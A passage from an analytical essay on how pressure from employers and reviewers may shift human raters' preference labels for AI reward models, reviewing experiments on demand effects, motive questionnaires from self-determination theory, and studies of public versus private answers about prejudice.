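The fieldwork shows why raters might change their answers but doesn't measure by how much. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how much people's choices changed when researchers deliberately influenced them. Their participants learned a delivery game in which a van moves around a grid. Players lose points for each move, gain a few for collecting coins, gain 50 for reaching the destination, and lose 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of routes, each at most three moves long.

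The researchers wanted those choices to fit a rule that a training algorithm might assume, and they tested three such rules. Partial return favours the route that has collected more points so far. Regret favours the route that comes closer to the best possible play, so it also takes into account where the van ends up. If one van picks up a coin but drives away from the destination, while the other heads straight for the destination, partial return favours the first van and regret favours the second. The third rule, change in expected return, favours the route that raises the van's expected final score more, including through lucky moves. It differs from regret only when chance affects where the van goes.

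The team tried to influence choices in several ways. In one experiment it displayed each path's score under a rule, without telling participants to use it. In another it taught participants a rule, corrected their practice answers, and asked them to apply it, for instance by choosing the path with "the highest score so far". It also ran this training with a different game for the final choices. In the mildest experiment it changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with partial return or regret in these experiments, where chance played no part.

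| Intervention | Rule | Participants (influenced / control) | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
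| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying a number moved choices by 20 to 27 percentage points. Rewording the question moved them 10 points towards partial return but had no clear effect for regret. Training also had less effect for regret, partly because people already tended to follow that rule. The researchers suspect fatigue contributed in the new game, since regret is harder to calculate.

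The team tested the third rule by adding tunnels that sent the van to a random place and asking ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Their choices moved significantly towards regret, which the team had not intended, but not towards change in expected return, where any shift was not significant.

Participants did not fully agree with the rule that shifted their answers most. The team asked the people it had taught a rule how often they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Average agreement in the original game was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. In the new game the averages were 4.8 and 6.6, yet partial return gained 26 points there and regret gained nothing. People can evidently apply a standard consistently while only partly agreeing with it.

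This is quite different from complying out of fear or guilt. Participants who had learned a rule were answering a question about that rule, much as a rater applies a company policy, and the researchers were trying to change how people expressed their values without changing the values themselves. The influence was not necessarily harmful. Programs trained on the influenced choices usually played the game better, because those choices fitted the algorithm's assumptions more closely. That result could be checked against the game's known scoring system, but no comparable standard exists for tact.

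The estimates are also rough. Each group had only nine or ten people, who supplied up to 50 labels each, and the significance tests treated the labels as independent observations, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Exclusions in the teaching experiment were also uneven. The researchers dropped 9 of 19 control participants for poor comprehension or inattention, but only 1 of 11 who had learned regret. The score-display experiment had larger groups, but it recruited only Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rating of at least 99%. Workers who have satisfied nearly all their previous clients may be unusually quick to notice what a client wants.

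### Sizes from survey research

Researchers have studied a similar pressure in surveys and experiments, where people give the answer they think the researcher wants. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth deliberately encouraged this in 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money or choosing between risks. Some participants read that the researchers expected people to choose a higher amount than they normally would, while others read that they expected a lower one. On average, the two groups' choices differed by only 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers said that a higher or lower choice would do them a favour, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations.

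Such effects can be roughly converted into shifts in preference labels. When raters split evenly between two answers, their choices have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If pressure is equally strong in both directions, a hint would shift an even split to about 53–47, and an open request would shift it to 65–35. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these shifts would create errors of about 0.13 and 0.62 in the estimated reward difference.

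The political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found that answers moved even less in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019). They repeated five experiments with a total of more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results, and even paying participants to respond as the researchers expected did not consistently change them.

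Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor compared direct questions with list experiments, which conceal each person's answer, across 30 years of studies on sensitive subjects in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020). Results from the two methods typically differed by less than 10 percentage points, and hardly at all on some subjects. A bias of 10 points would turn an even split into 60–40, an error of about 0.41 in the reward difference.

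These figures may understate the effect on paid raters. A survey respondent usually meets a hint once and has no job to lose, whereas a rater may receive corrections for months from someone who can end her contract. Mummolo and Peterson's reassuring result also concerns differences between groups that saw different versions of a survey, which participants can't easily distort when they see only one version. A rater sees both answers side by side, so she only has to recognise which one is safer to choose.

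There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. Blair and his colleagues studied questions that researchers had singled out as sensitive, such as questions about prejudice or vote buying, while many preference labels concern emails and recipes. Few rating tasks contain anything as blunt as a request for a favour. Some raters also have little at stake. In *‘Neither work nor leisure’*, Muldoon and Apostolidis (2023) surveyed 1,189 people in the United Kingdom who did small online tasks. Most were satisfied despite earning well below the minimum wage. In 17 longer interviews, people described the tasks as a way to pass the time or earn a little extra for entertainment, not as real work. A rejected label matters less to someone in that position than it did to the Venezuelan workers.

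It therefore seems reasonable to assume that raters who depend on the income shift by at least a few percentage points on contested questions where the wanted answer is obvious. Shifts of 20 points or more are possible, as the delivery game showed, but that experiment used explicit cues and training. It would be wrong to apply such a figure to a whole dataset.

### The most and least exposed labels

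How far a given pressure moves a label should depend on how strongly the rater already leans one way. One simple way to represent this is to let the pressure add an amount $\delta$ to the difference in reward, $\Delta$, between the cautious and the blunt answer:

$$P(\text{cautious}) = \sigma(\Delta + \delta).$$

With $\delta = 1$, a rater who was evenly divided chooses the cautious answer 73% of the time, a rise of 23 points. A rater with a firm opinion, who would have chosen it only 5% of the time, chooses it about 12% of the time, a rise of 7 points. Real pressure may not work like extra reward, and a credible threat of dismissal could override even a firm opinion, but milder pressures should change answers mostly on close calls.

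Labels are most vulnerable to pressure when the choice is close, the rater can easily tell which answer the employer wants, and no fact settles the matter. Examples include whether a chatbot should volunteer a prognosis, whether a joke about religion is acceptable, and how warmly to answer a lonely user. Raters without a settled opinion on such questions are especially easy to sway. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in particular directions, so it may not average out.

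Pressure distorts labels least when someone can check them independently. If the question is whether a program runs or a quotation is genuine, the employer normally wants the correct answer, and pressure mostly makes raters more careful. Questions of taste are also fairly safe if the employer has no visible preference. A rater can say which of two poems is funnier without worrying about what the employer wants. But if her pay depends on agreeing with other raters, she has to work out which poem they will find funnier.

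## Asking raters for their motives, and whether the questionnaires separate them

A developer may know that jokes about religion and questions about dying expose raters to pressure, but not know which labels the pressure affected. The developer could ask the raters. Psychologists who work with self-determination theory have a standard format for this, in which people read a question beginning with "why" and rate a list of reasons. The format would be easy to copy for preference labels, but people's ratings of different reasons tend to rise and fall together, so a high score for guilt doesn't rule out a high score for conviction.

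### The job, the kind of task or the single label

A researcher could ask a rater why she works hard at her job, why she judges medical questions the way she does, or why she chose the cautious answer about the father's cancer. Her answer to the first question would describe her in general, and her answer to the second how she handles one subject. Only the third question concerns a particular label, her choice between the two cancer answers, which a developer might discard.

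In *The Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale*, Gagné, Forest and colleagues (2014) tested a questionnaire about work motivation on 3,435 workers in nine countries. They asked people why they put effort into their job. Earlier researchers had asked "Why do you do this job?", but Gagné and colleagues avoided that question because a job is by definition an exchange of work for money, so people are likely to answer that they do it for the money. A question for raters should also avoid wording that invites this answer.

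Gagné and colleagues mention that other researchers have measured motivation separately for different tasks within one job. For raters, the tasks might be judging medical prompts, jokes and poems. If the scores showed that a rater judges poems freely but jokes anxiously, a developer would know to examine her ratings of jokes. But she may sincerely dislike some of the jokes and reject others out of fear, and a single score for jokes could not show which rejections were sincere.

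Some evidence suggests that motives vary a lot between acts, even within one part of life. Sheldon, Osin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Dimensionality of the Relative Autonomy Continuum*, gave the same list of reasons to four groups of students. Two groups, one American and one Russian, explained why they had chosen their main subject, and two explained why they went to class. For choice of subject, scores for avoiding guilt and loss of self-worth averaged 2.20 among the Americans and 1.67 among the Russians. For attendance, the averages were 3.66 and 3.21. The groups contained different people, which may account for part of the gap, but the pattern is plausible, since a student can be glad to study physics and still have to force himself to attend the lectures. If motives differ this much between two decisions about the same degree, a score for a rater's motives across the whole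 job is a poor guide to the motive behind any one label.

A rater who compares 100 pairs of answers in a day and rates six reasons for each choice has to make 600 extra ratings. Data workers often hurry already, so many of these ratings would be careless. A developer would do better to ask about a sample of labels, chosen mainly from contested subjects where raters can easily guess which answer the employer wants.

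### From schoolwork to preference labels

The format comes from the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which Richard Ryan and James Connell published in 1989. Howard and colleagues describe it as the first scale to measure distinct types of regulation. Ryan and Connell asked schoolchildren why they did particular things at school, using 18 items that covered external, introjected, identified and intrinsic reasons. Researchers have since adapted it to sport, weight loss and drinking. Respondents rate each reason, and the researcher averages the ratings for each kind of reason, so respondents don't need to know the theory or diagnose their own motivation.

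The same format might look like this for a single label. The wording is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it as a scale. A rater who has just chosen the cautious answer sees the question "Why did you choose this answer over the other one?" and rates each reason from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely):

- Amotivation: "I don't know. I just picked one."
- External regulation: "Because a reviewer might have marked the other choice as wrong."
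- Introjected regulation: "Because I would have felt guilty about choosing the other one."
- Identified regulation: "Because I think it is important that people get answers like this one."
- Integrated regulation: "Because this choice fits with the other things I value."
- Intrinsic motivation: "Because I enjoyed reading it more."

The six items omit the most common reason for a judgement, which is that it seems correct. Ryan and Connell were asking about actions, but a label is often a judgement. Suppose a rater rejects a summary because it gets a date wrong. None of the six reasons fits her well. She might give the identified reason a 6 because she cares about accuracy, or a 2 because she doesn't think a summary of a minor football match is important. The list could include "Because it is the better answer", but the theory has no category for this, and raters who had only guessed what the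 reviewer wanted would probably agree with it too.

The nearest precedent for asking about narrower decisions is a 2016 study in development research, in which Ana Vaz, Pierre Pratley and Sabina Alkire used questions of this kind to measure women's autonomy in Chad. EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, lists the 72 items, which cover matters such as paid work, major household purchases and feeding infants. People rate each item on a four-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The reasons include getting into trouble otherwise, keeping others from thinking poorly of one, and believing that something is right whether or not others agree. Some items cover reasons for not doing something. A woman without paid work, for instance, can report that she would get into trouble if she had it. A rater could explain in the same way why she turned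 down the blunt answer.

Even these questions are about habits. A woman in Chad explains why she takes part in household purchases in general, not in a particular one. The question she answers is closer to one about medical prompts than to one about the father's cancer.

### One score for several motives

Researchers often combine the ratings into a relative autonomy index, which adds autonomous motives and subtracts controlled ones. Howard and colleagues give the standard version:

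$$\text{index} = 2 \times \text{intrinsic} + \text{identified} - \text{introjected} - 2 \times \text{external}$$

The weights follow the theory's ordering, so the motives at either end count double. The questionnaire from Chad merges the autonomous motives into one score with a weight of 3, and weights introjected motivation at −1 and external motivation at −2. A researcher copying the questionnaire would need to check the headings, because EMERGE lists reasons such as enjoying the activity under introjected motivation. This is presumably a mistake, but following it would mean subtracting enjoyment instead of adding it.

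A single number is convenient for filtering, since a developer could discard every label below some cutoff. But very different motives can produce the same number. Suppose two raters chose the cautious answer and gave these ratings:

| | Intrinsic | Identified | Introjected | External | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 + 6 − 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 + 4 − 2 − 10 = 0 |

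Rater A would have felt very guilty about choosing the blunt answer and also strongly believes in the cautious one. Rater B feels little guilt but is quite worried about the reviewer. The index gives both labels the same score, even though a developer looking for guilt would want to examine only A's and one looking for fear of reviewers would start with B's. Because the weights add up to zero, an indifferent rater who gave every reason a 1 would also score 0, and so would a deeply conflicted rater who gave every reason a 7.

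This is a particular problem for moral questions. When a rater rejects a racist joke out of both guilt and conviction, each point of guilt cancels a point of conviction in the index, even if the guilt comes from the conviction.

Howard and colleagues found no evidence for the index's weights in their own results or in earlier work. A 2016 study by Howard and three co-authors gives one reason to doubt them. It used a bifactor model, which treats each answer as reflecting both a general factor, here a person's overall degree of self-determination, and a specific factor for the kind of motive in question. The introjected items, which concern guilt, were positively related to the general factor, and the external items, which concern outside pressure, had no significant relation to it. If the weights were right, both sets of items should have been negatively related to it.

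Sheldon and colleagues defend the index but would drop the unequal weights. They collected every item they could find from existing scales, simplified the wording, and kept 24 items in six groups. Weighted and unweighted versions of the index correlated above 0.95 and predicted students' well-being equally well, so they preferred the unweighted version, which makes fewer assumptions. The journal article that followed, *Evaluating the Dimensionality of Self-Determination Theory's Relative Autonomy Continuum* (2017), also recommends an unweighted index as the most efficient indicator of the overall quality of someone's motivation. Equal weights would change little for the two raters above, since A would still score 0 and B would score 1. Well-being is also an odd test for this purpose, because a score might predict very well which students are happy and still be useless for deciding which labels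 fear has altered.

Subtraction also magnifies measurement error. If two scales vary by the same amount, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\rho_D = \frac{\bar{\rho} - r}{1 - r},$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average reliability of the two scales (1 would mean no random error) and $r$ is the correlation between them, which runs from −1 to 1. The closer the two scales are to measuring the same thing, the more of their difference is noise. In the Indonesian sample of Gagné and colleagues, the identified and introjected scales had reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.86, which is good, but they correlated at 0.75. The formula then gives 0.60, so about 40% of the variation in the difference between conviction and guilt would be random error.

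One alternative is to keep the scores separate and look at each person's pattern. Howard and colleagues favour this for some purposes because people usually report several motives at once. Applied to labels, this approach would put raters A and B in different groups.

### The dispute over the continuum

Sheldon and colleagues compare subtracting controlled motives to the usual practice of reversing the ratings of negatively worded questionnaire items before averaging. The comparison holds only if the motives are points on one line. Ryan and Connell proposed such a line in 1989. If they were right, neighbouring motives should correlate strongly, and the correlations should weaken or turn negative as the distance between motives grows.

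Howard and colleagues tested this on their 486 samples, which covered more than 205,000 people and 13 questionnaires. After they corrected for measurement error, the average correlations mostly followed the predicted order. Intrinsic motivation correlated at 0.31 with introjected regulation, −0.09 with external regulation and −0.48 with amotivation. When they placed the six kinds of motivation on a single line according to how closely they were related, the line accounted for 99.75% of the variation.

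That figure describes average relations among six scores, so particular scores could still have serious problems. At the autonomous end, people who scored high on one kind of motivation almost always scored high on the others. Intrinsic motivation correlated at 0.82 with integrated regulation and 0.85 with identified regulation, and integrated and identified regulation correlated at 0.91. Howard and colleagues concluded that their results did not support a separate scale for integrated regulation, and that psychologists should either drop it from the theory or find a new way to measure it. So the former hospice nurse, whose choice illustrated integrated regulation, would probably get much the same scores as a colleague who simply thinks caution is important.

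The averages also hide large differences between questionnaires. In nine samples of students who completed the Academic Motivation Scale, identified and external regulation correlated at 0.94, although the theory classes the first as autonomous motivation and the second as controlled. In 27 samples that used the Self-Regulation Questionnaire for physical education, the same correlation was −0.26. Howard and colleagues could not explain most of this variation by country, age, sex or activity. A researcher who adapts a scale to preference labels therefore can't assume that the motives will fall into the usual order.

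In 2014 Emanuela Chemolli and Marylène Gagné had gone further and argued that there was no continuum. They applied Rasch analysis, which tests whether a single underlying quantity can account for people's answers to every item, to one scale about work and one about education. No single quantity could, and they concluded that motives differ in kind and that researchers should stop using the index. Sheldon and colleagues reply that the test was unsuitable because it assumes that, once a person's position on the continuum is known, their answer to one item does not help predict their answer to another. Two items about guilt will always break this assumption, because someone who agrees with one is likely to agree with the other, whatever their position on the continuum.

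The reply is a fair defence of the continuum, but if two people at the same position can differ in how guilty they feel, a single score cannot measure guilt. The bifactor study supports this reading, since its general factor explained 38% of the variation in employees' emotional commitment to their organisation and the specific kinds of motive explained some more. Gagné co-authored that study and the meta-analysis, both of which found a continuum, so the two camps are closer than the 2014 article suggests. Researchers sympathetic to the theory go further in its favour: *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 meta-analyses and stressed their support for the theory's classification of motives.

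The order of the motives seems mostly right as a description of averages. That doesn't justify using the index as a filter, because filtering requires judging individual cases, and the most important cases are those in which guilt and conviction occur together.

### A questionnaire for crowdworkers

The people most like preference raters in this research are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. In *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers*, Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2017) first tried two existing work questionnaires on workers in the United States who used the platform CrowdFlower. They changed the wording only where they had to. CrowdFlower workers have no job to lose, for example, so an item about losing one's job became one about not being offered enough tasks. Each questionnaire went to 500 people, and after the team removed careless responses, 424 remained for one and 414 for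 the other.

Both questionnaires failed the team's confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers group together as the theory predicts. The team judged the fit partly by an index on which 1 is perfect, 0.95 is good and 0.90 is the least acceptable value. For the Work Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivation Scale, the team could not estimate the full model because identified and integrated regulation were indistinguishable. With the two merged, the model reached 0.908 but failed another of the team's criteria. The best usable version of Gagné and colleagues' scale reached 0.895. Only a cut-down version of the first scale fitted well, but it left out intrinsic motivation and social pressure, and it implied that people who saw no point in the work were also more likely to consider it personally important.

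The introjected items were especially hard to separate from the others. Two of those in Gagné and colleagues' scale, about feeling proud of oneself and proving something to oneself, grouped with the identified items, which measure conviction. When the team removed weak items one by one, the remaining introjected items either formed no group of their own or were very hard to tell apart from the social pressure items.

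Posch and colleagues then built a new scale. They began with 44 candidate items, mostly from existing questionnaires, and cut them to 36 using the answers of 1,000 American workers. After a further round with 1,000 workers in Spain and 1,200 in India, they kept 18 items, three each for amotivation, material reward, social pressure, introjected regulation, identified regulation and intrinsic motivation. They left out integrated regulation because it is known to be hard to separate from the neighbouring types of motivation. All three introjected items concern bad feelings: having a bad conscience, feeling ashamed of oneself and feeling bad about oneself.

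To test the final version, the team surveyed 900 workers in each of ten countries. More than a third of the responses failed the attention checks, which left 5,857 people. The fit was good, at 0.965. The correlations between the scales, corrected for measurement error, were:

| | Money | Social pressure | Introjected | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | 0.13 | | | |
| Introjected | 0.11 | 0.60 | | |
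| Identified | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | |
| Intrinsic | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Guilt and shame (introjection) were closer to social pressure than to conviction, as the theory predicts, but were still distinct from social pressure by a standard test. A common factor explained an average of 62% of the variation in the three introjection items, more than the 36% that introjection and social pressure shared (the square of their 0.60 correlation).

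Caring about money was almost unrelated to other controlled motives such as guilt and social pressure, and workers who cared more about it also tended to find the tasks more interesting and more important to their goals. Yet the relative autonomy index counts money as external regulation and subtracts it at double weight. A version for raters should measure fear of a reviewer separately from the wish to be paid.

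Posch and colleagues' scale measures why people put effort into CrowdFlower tasks in general, not why they chose a particular label. Its items on identified motivation are about careers, lifestyles and other personal objectives, so a worker could score highly because the job pays for her studies, even if she has no firm view about any answer she judged. Workers also reported little guilt, averaging 2.25 on the seven-point scale, compared with 6.05 for money. Perhaps few people feel guilty about ten-cent tasks, or perhaps they don't like to say so. Posch and colleagues cite an experiment by Judd Antin and Aaron Shaw in which American workers overstated their reasons for working on Amazon Mechanical Turk, including fun, money and a sense of purpose. A rater who fears losing her contract has a stronger incentive than those workers to give the reason that sounds best.

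### Guilt between pressure and conviction

The proposal to filter labels depends heavily on introjected regulation, because people who act from guilt are the hardest to detect by other means. The theory counts introjected regulation as a controlled motive, but in Howard and colleagues' averages it correlated about as strongly with identified regulation (0.60) as with external regulation (given as 0.60 in one place and 0.56 in another). They therefore advise against the common simplification of adding introjected and external scores together as "controlled motivation".

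The side on which guilt falls depends on the questionnaire. Here the crowdworker scale stands beside five others that Howard and colleagues examined, all with correction for measurement error:

| Questionnaire | Introjected with identified | Introjected with external |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Regulation in Sport Questionnaire | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Crowdworker scale | 0.45 | 0.60 (social pressure) |
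| Self-Regulation Questionnaire (physical education) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Academic Motivation Scale | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire-2 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Part of the reason may be that some questionnaires combine two kinds of introjection. People can act to feel proud as well as to avoid shame, and Gagné and colleagues deliberately included both. Sheldon and colleagues separated them and arranged their six scales along an arc, with intrinsic motivation at 0 degrees, identified regulation at 11, seeking pride at 63, avoiding guilt and shame at 103, external regulation at 133, and amotivation at 184. Guilt is therefore 30 degrees from external regulation and 92 from identified regulation, so a questionnaire for raters should ask about guilt and leave pride out. Pride can't be the whole explanation, though.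 The original exercise questionnaire has an item about feeling ashamed after missing a session, and its successor shows one of the closest links between introjection and identified regulation in the table. People who miss a session may feel ashamed because they think exercise matters.

The correlation between introjected and identified regulation also varied by language in Gagné and colleagues' samples, from 0.20 in German to 0.75 in Indonesian, before correction for measurement error. The German figure is doubtful because both scales were unreliable in that language, but the English correlation was also fairly high, at 0.54. A developer with raters in several countries could not safely assume that a given guilt score means the same thing everywhere.

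All these correlations come from comparing people, whereas a filter would have to compare labels. Exercisers who feel more guilt than others may also value exercise more, but this doesn't show that one rater feels both guilt and conviction about the same labels. She might reject jokes about religion from guilt alone and correct false dates from conviction alone. If so, asking about each label could separate her motives better than the existing studies suggest. It could also separate them less well, if she gives the same answers about her motives every time to finish sooner.

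For now, the most promising contrast is the rough one between feeling pushed, by other people or by guilt, and standing behind the choice. Posch and colleagues' results suggest that paid online workers can report these separately, at least about their work in general. The contrast between introjected and integrated regulation best matches the difference between compliance and endorsement, but it can't yet be measured reliably because no existing scale reliably separates integrated from identified regulation. A researcher could drop the integrated item and compare guilt with identified regulation. That would still be useful, since a rater who says she thinks an answer is important and felt no guilt has given a fairly clear report.

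Even this comparison would be noisy for a single label. In the crowdworker data, the introjected and identified scales had three items each, with reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.87, and their uncorrected correlation was 0.39. By the earlier formula, the difference between the two scores has a reliability of about 0.75. Most raters would tolerate at most one item per scale after every choice. If items about labels work as well as items about the job, the reliability would then fall to about 0.5, so half the variation in the measure would be random error. Averaging a rater's answers over twenty medical questions would remove most of the error, but the average would not show which of the twenty labels to discard.

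## Whether motive scores find answers given under pressure

A questionnaire could separate fear, guilt and conviction perfectly and still fail to identify the labels that pressure changed, because people who feel pressured may give the same answer they would have given anyway. Researchers could test the scores by asking people about their motives and then comparing their answers in front of an audience with their answers in private. If the scores work, the people who report acting under pressure should be the ones whose answers change.

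It would be easier to check whether motive scores predict good work, but that wouldn't show whether they find answers given under pressure. A rater who fears an audit may do work that looks excellent, reading both answers twice and catching every wrong date, and still choose the cautious answer about the father's cancer because she thinks the auditor wants it.

Nobody appears to have run the audience test on preference labels. Psychologists have run a similar test on opinions about race, where many people know which answer others will approve of.

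### Answers about race in private and in public

People may avoid expressing prejudice because they think it is wrong or because they expect others to disapprove. In 1998 Ashby Plant and Patricia Devine published two scales that measure these motives separately. The internal scale includes the item "Being nonprejudiced toward Black people is important to my self-concept". On the external scale, people report whether they try to appear unprejudiced because of pressure from others or to avoid their disapproval. The scales roughly correspond to identified and external regulation in self-determination theory.

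The two scores were only weakly correlated (−0.14 on average across four samples), so a person could score high on both, neither or just one. The scores were more clearly separated than those Posch and colleagues got with crowdworkers.

Plant and Devine found that people with mainly external motives endorsed fewer stereotypes when they answered to an experimenter than when anonymous. Plant, Devine and Brazy (2003), in *The Bogus Pipeline and Motivations to Respond Without Prejudice*, repeated the comparison with 189 psychology students, 94% of them White. The students had completed the motive scales in a large testing session early in the semester. The researchers invited only those who scored in the top or bottom 30% on each scale, and the experimenter who met them did not know their scores.

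Each student rated how characteristic 35 traits were of Black people, from −3 to +3. Fourteen of the traits, such as "lazy" and "athletic", belonged to the cultural stereotype, and the ratings of these added up to a score between −42 and 42. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three conditions. Some filled in a questionnaire privately and dropped it into a box, some gave their ratings aloud to the experimenter, and some answered while wired to a fake lie detector. The average stereotype scores were:

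| Motives for avoiding prejudice | Private | Public | Fake lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly external | 10.21 | 1.79 | 7.67 |
| Mainly internal | 0.53 | −3.69 | 0.50 |
| Both strong | −2.93 | 2.93 | 5.79 |
| Both weak | 4.44 | 2.21 | 4.44 |

Students with mainly external motives endorsed the stereotype far less in public than in private. No other group's answers differed significantly between the two conditions. A motive questionnaire completed well before the experiment had therefore identified the group whose answers depended on who was listening. This is the most encouraging evidence for the proposal to filter preference labels.

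Unlike the motive scores, a measure of opinions did not show whose answers depended on the setting. The students had completed a standard scale of attitudes towards Black people, and those with more prejudiced attitudes endorsed more of the stereotype overall. But the setting did not affect their answers significantly more than it affected other students'. By analogy, a rater's reasons for choosing might tell a developer whether she gives up her preference for blunt answers when a reviewer is watching, but knowing that she has the preference would not.

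However, a high external score alone was not enough to predict the change. Students with strong motives of both kinds scored higher in public than in private, though that difference could easily be chance. This supports the idea that pressure counts against endorsement mainly when a person has no reason they accept for giving the same answer. A filter that removed everyone with a high external score would have discarded these students along with those whose motives were mainly external, although only the second group seems to have hidden its opinions. Subtracting the external score from the internal one has other faults, but it would have worked better here because the result is lowest for people with mainly external motives.

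A motive score would have to be relative to find answers given under pressure. The students whom the researchers classed as low in internal motivation averaged 5.92 on a scale from 1 to 9, above the midpoint. They were low only compared with the others, who averaged 8.92. If a developer had assumed that every student who leaned towards agreeing that avoiding prejudice was personally important had answered sincerely, it would probably have missed many of those who changed their answers.

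The study was also small, with about 14 students in each condition of the main comparison, so the estimated drop of 8.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 15. Students with mainly internal motives dropped by 4.2 points, but the groups were too small to establish that the two drops really differ. Choosing students with extreme scores also made any effect easier to see. If the two scales are unrelated, only about 36% of people fall in the top or bottom 30% on both, and the scores would presumably predict less about everyone else.

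Even a larger study of this design would identify only a group, because each student answered in one condition and nobody knows which individuals would have answered differently in another. Some students with mainly external motives may have had no prejudiced opinions to hide. The scales also measure a student's motives on a whole subject, not the reason for each trait rating. At best, the results suggest that a developer could find raters whose labels on one subject are worth checking.

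Guilt fits the proposal less well than fear of disapproval does. In Plant and Devine's earlier work, people with strong internal motives reported guilt and self-criticism when they broke their own standards about prejudice, while people with weak internal motives did not, even after violations of similar size. Guilt therefore accompanied conviction, whereas the external scale, which did predict a change in answers, is about other people's reactions. A developer could take this as some support for asking raters whether they feared a reviewer, but not for discarding labels because the rater would have felt guilty.

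### The fake lie detector

Comparing public with private answers assumes that the private ones are closer to what people really think. Some psychologists in the 1970s doubted this and tried to make people answer honestly with a method called the bogus pipeline. The experimenter connects a person to an impressive-looking machine and claims that it can read attitudes. People who believe this have little to gain from lying.

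Plant and colleagues attached electrodes to each student's wrist and sat the student at a joystick connected to a computer and two oscilloscopes. None of the equipment measured anything, but it appeared to tell the student's true opinions from deliberately false ones because the experimenter had secretly retrieved the student's earlier answers to a few questions about music, cars, movies and sports. After this demonstration, the student had to predict what the machine would show for each trait. The researchers excluded from the analysis the nine students who doubted the machine.

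On average, students endorsed more of the stereotype with the machine (4.51) than in public (0.72), the same pattern Harold Sigall and Richard Page found in 1971. The usual explanation is that the machine makes people admit what they otherwise hide. This explanation fits the students with mainly external motives, whose score with the machine (7.67) did not differ significantly from their private score (10.21).

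It doesn't fit the students with strong motives of both kinds as well. They had the lowest private score of any group, −2.93, but scored 5.79 with the machine. Plant and colleagues argue that these students sincerely reject the stereotype but know that it sometimes comes to mind, and that they expected the machine to detect this. Among them, those who predicted more stereotyped readings also felt more guilty (r = 0.50), though with only 14 students this fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The researchers think that people who had merely been faking would have no reason to feel guilty. That seems right for deliberate lies, but the students could also have been flattering themselves in private, and people who discover this may well feel guilty.

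If Plant and colleagues are right, a private answer and an unguarded reaction can differ even when both are genuine. A rater may laugh at a cruel joke and then decide that a chatbot should not tell it. Her label against the joke records a judgement she endorses. A developer who removed every influence on her might instead record what made her laugh.

### Pressure that backfires

So far, pressure has pushed answers towards what the audience wants. It may also push them the other way, in which case a scale designed to detect compliance would measure the wrong thing.

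Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages*, gave 103 non-Black students at a Canadian university one of three texts. One brochure explained why reducing prejudice is worthwhile and emphasised that the choice was the reader's. A second brochure urged readers to combat prejudice and comply with social norms. The third text only defined prejudice. All the students then completed two questionnaires, one about their reasons for avoiding prejudice and one measuring prejudice towards Black people.

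The brochure that stressed choice reduced prejudice compared with the definition alone, while the controlling brochure increased it (p < 0.04). Yet the motive scores, calculated as self-determined minus controlled motives, were nearly the same, averaging −2.54 for students who had read the controlling brochure and −2.57 for those who had read only the definition. Pressure had apparently changed people's answers without changing the motives they reported.

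In a second experiment, 109 students read either eight statements designed to bring one kind of motive to mind or only filler questions. For each statement they had to choose between agreeing "at least somewhat" and disagreeing "completely", which made agreement the easy option. They then wrote three sentences on the same theme. This time the motive scores changed, averaging 5.00 after the statements about personal value, 3.33 after the filler and 2.53 after the statements about obligation. Prejudice changed in the opposite direction, averaging 3.71, 4.04 and 4.43. A reaction-time test of automatic associations showed the same order.

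The change in motives may partly reflect students agreeing with statements similar to those they had agreed with a few minutes earlier. One of the statements about obligation was that prejudiced people are not well liked, and one item in the motive questionnaire gave as a reason that racist people are not well liked. The statements about personal value overlapped with the questionnaire in the same way.

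The motive scores also explained little of the effect on prejudice. When Legault and colleagues took the scores into account, the standardised effect in the brochure experiment fell from −0.61 to −0.48, so about a fifth of it came from the change in motive scores. In the second experiment, the share was about an eighth. Even these shares assume that motives caused prejudice and not the reverse. The design could not test that assumption, because the researchers varied the messages but only measured the motives.

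The baseline scores are also puzzling. Students who received no persuasive message averaged −2.57 in one experiment and 3.33 in the other, although they attended the same university and the researchers calculated the scores the same way. That gap is larger than the effect of either brochure or either set of statements. Because of this gap and a result that only just reached significance, the finding is too uncertain to base a filter on until other laboratories have repeated it.

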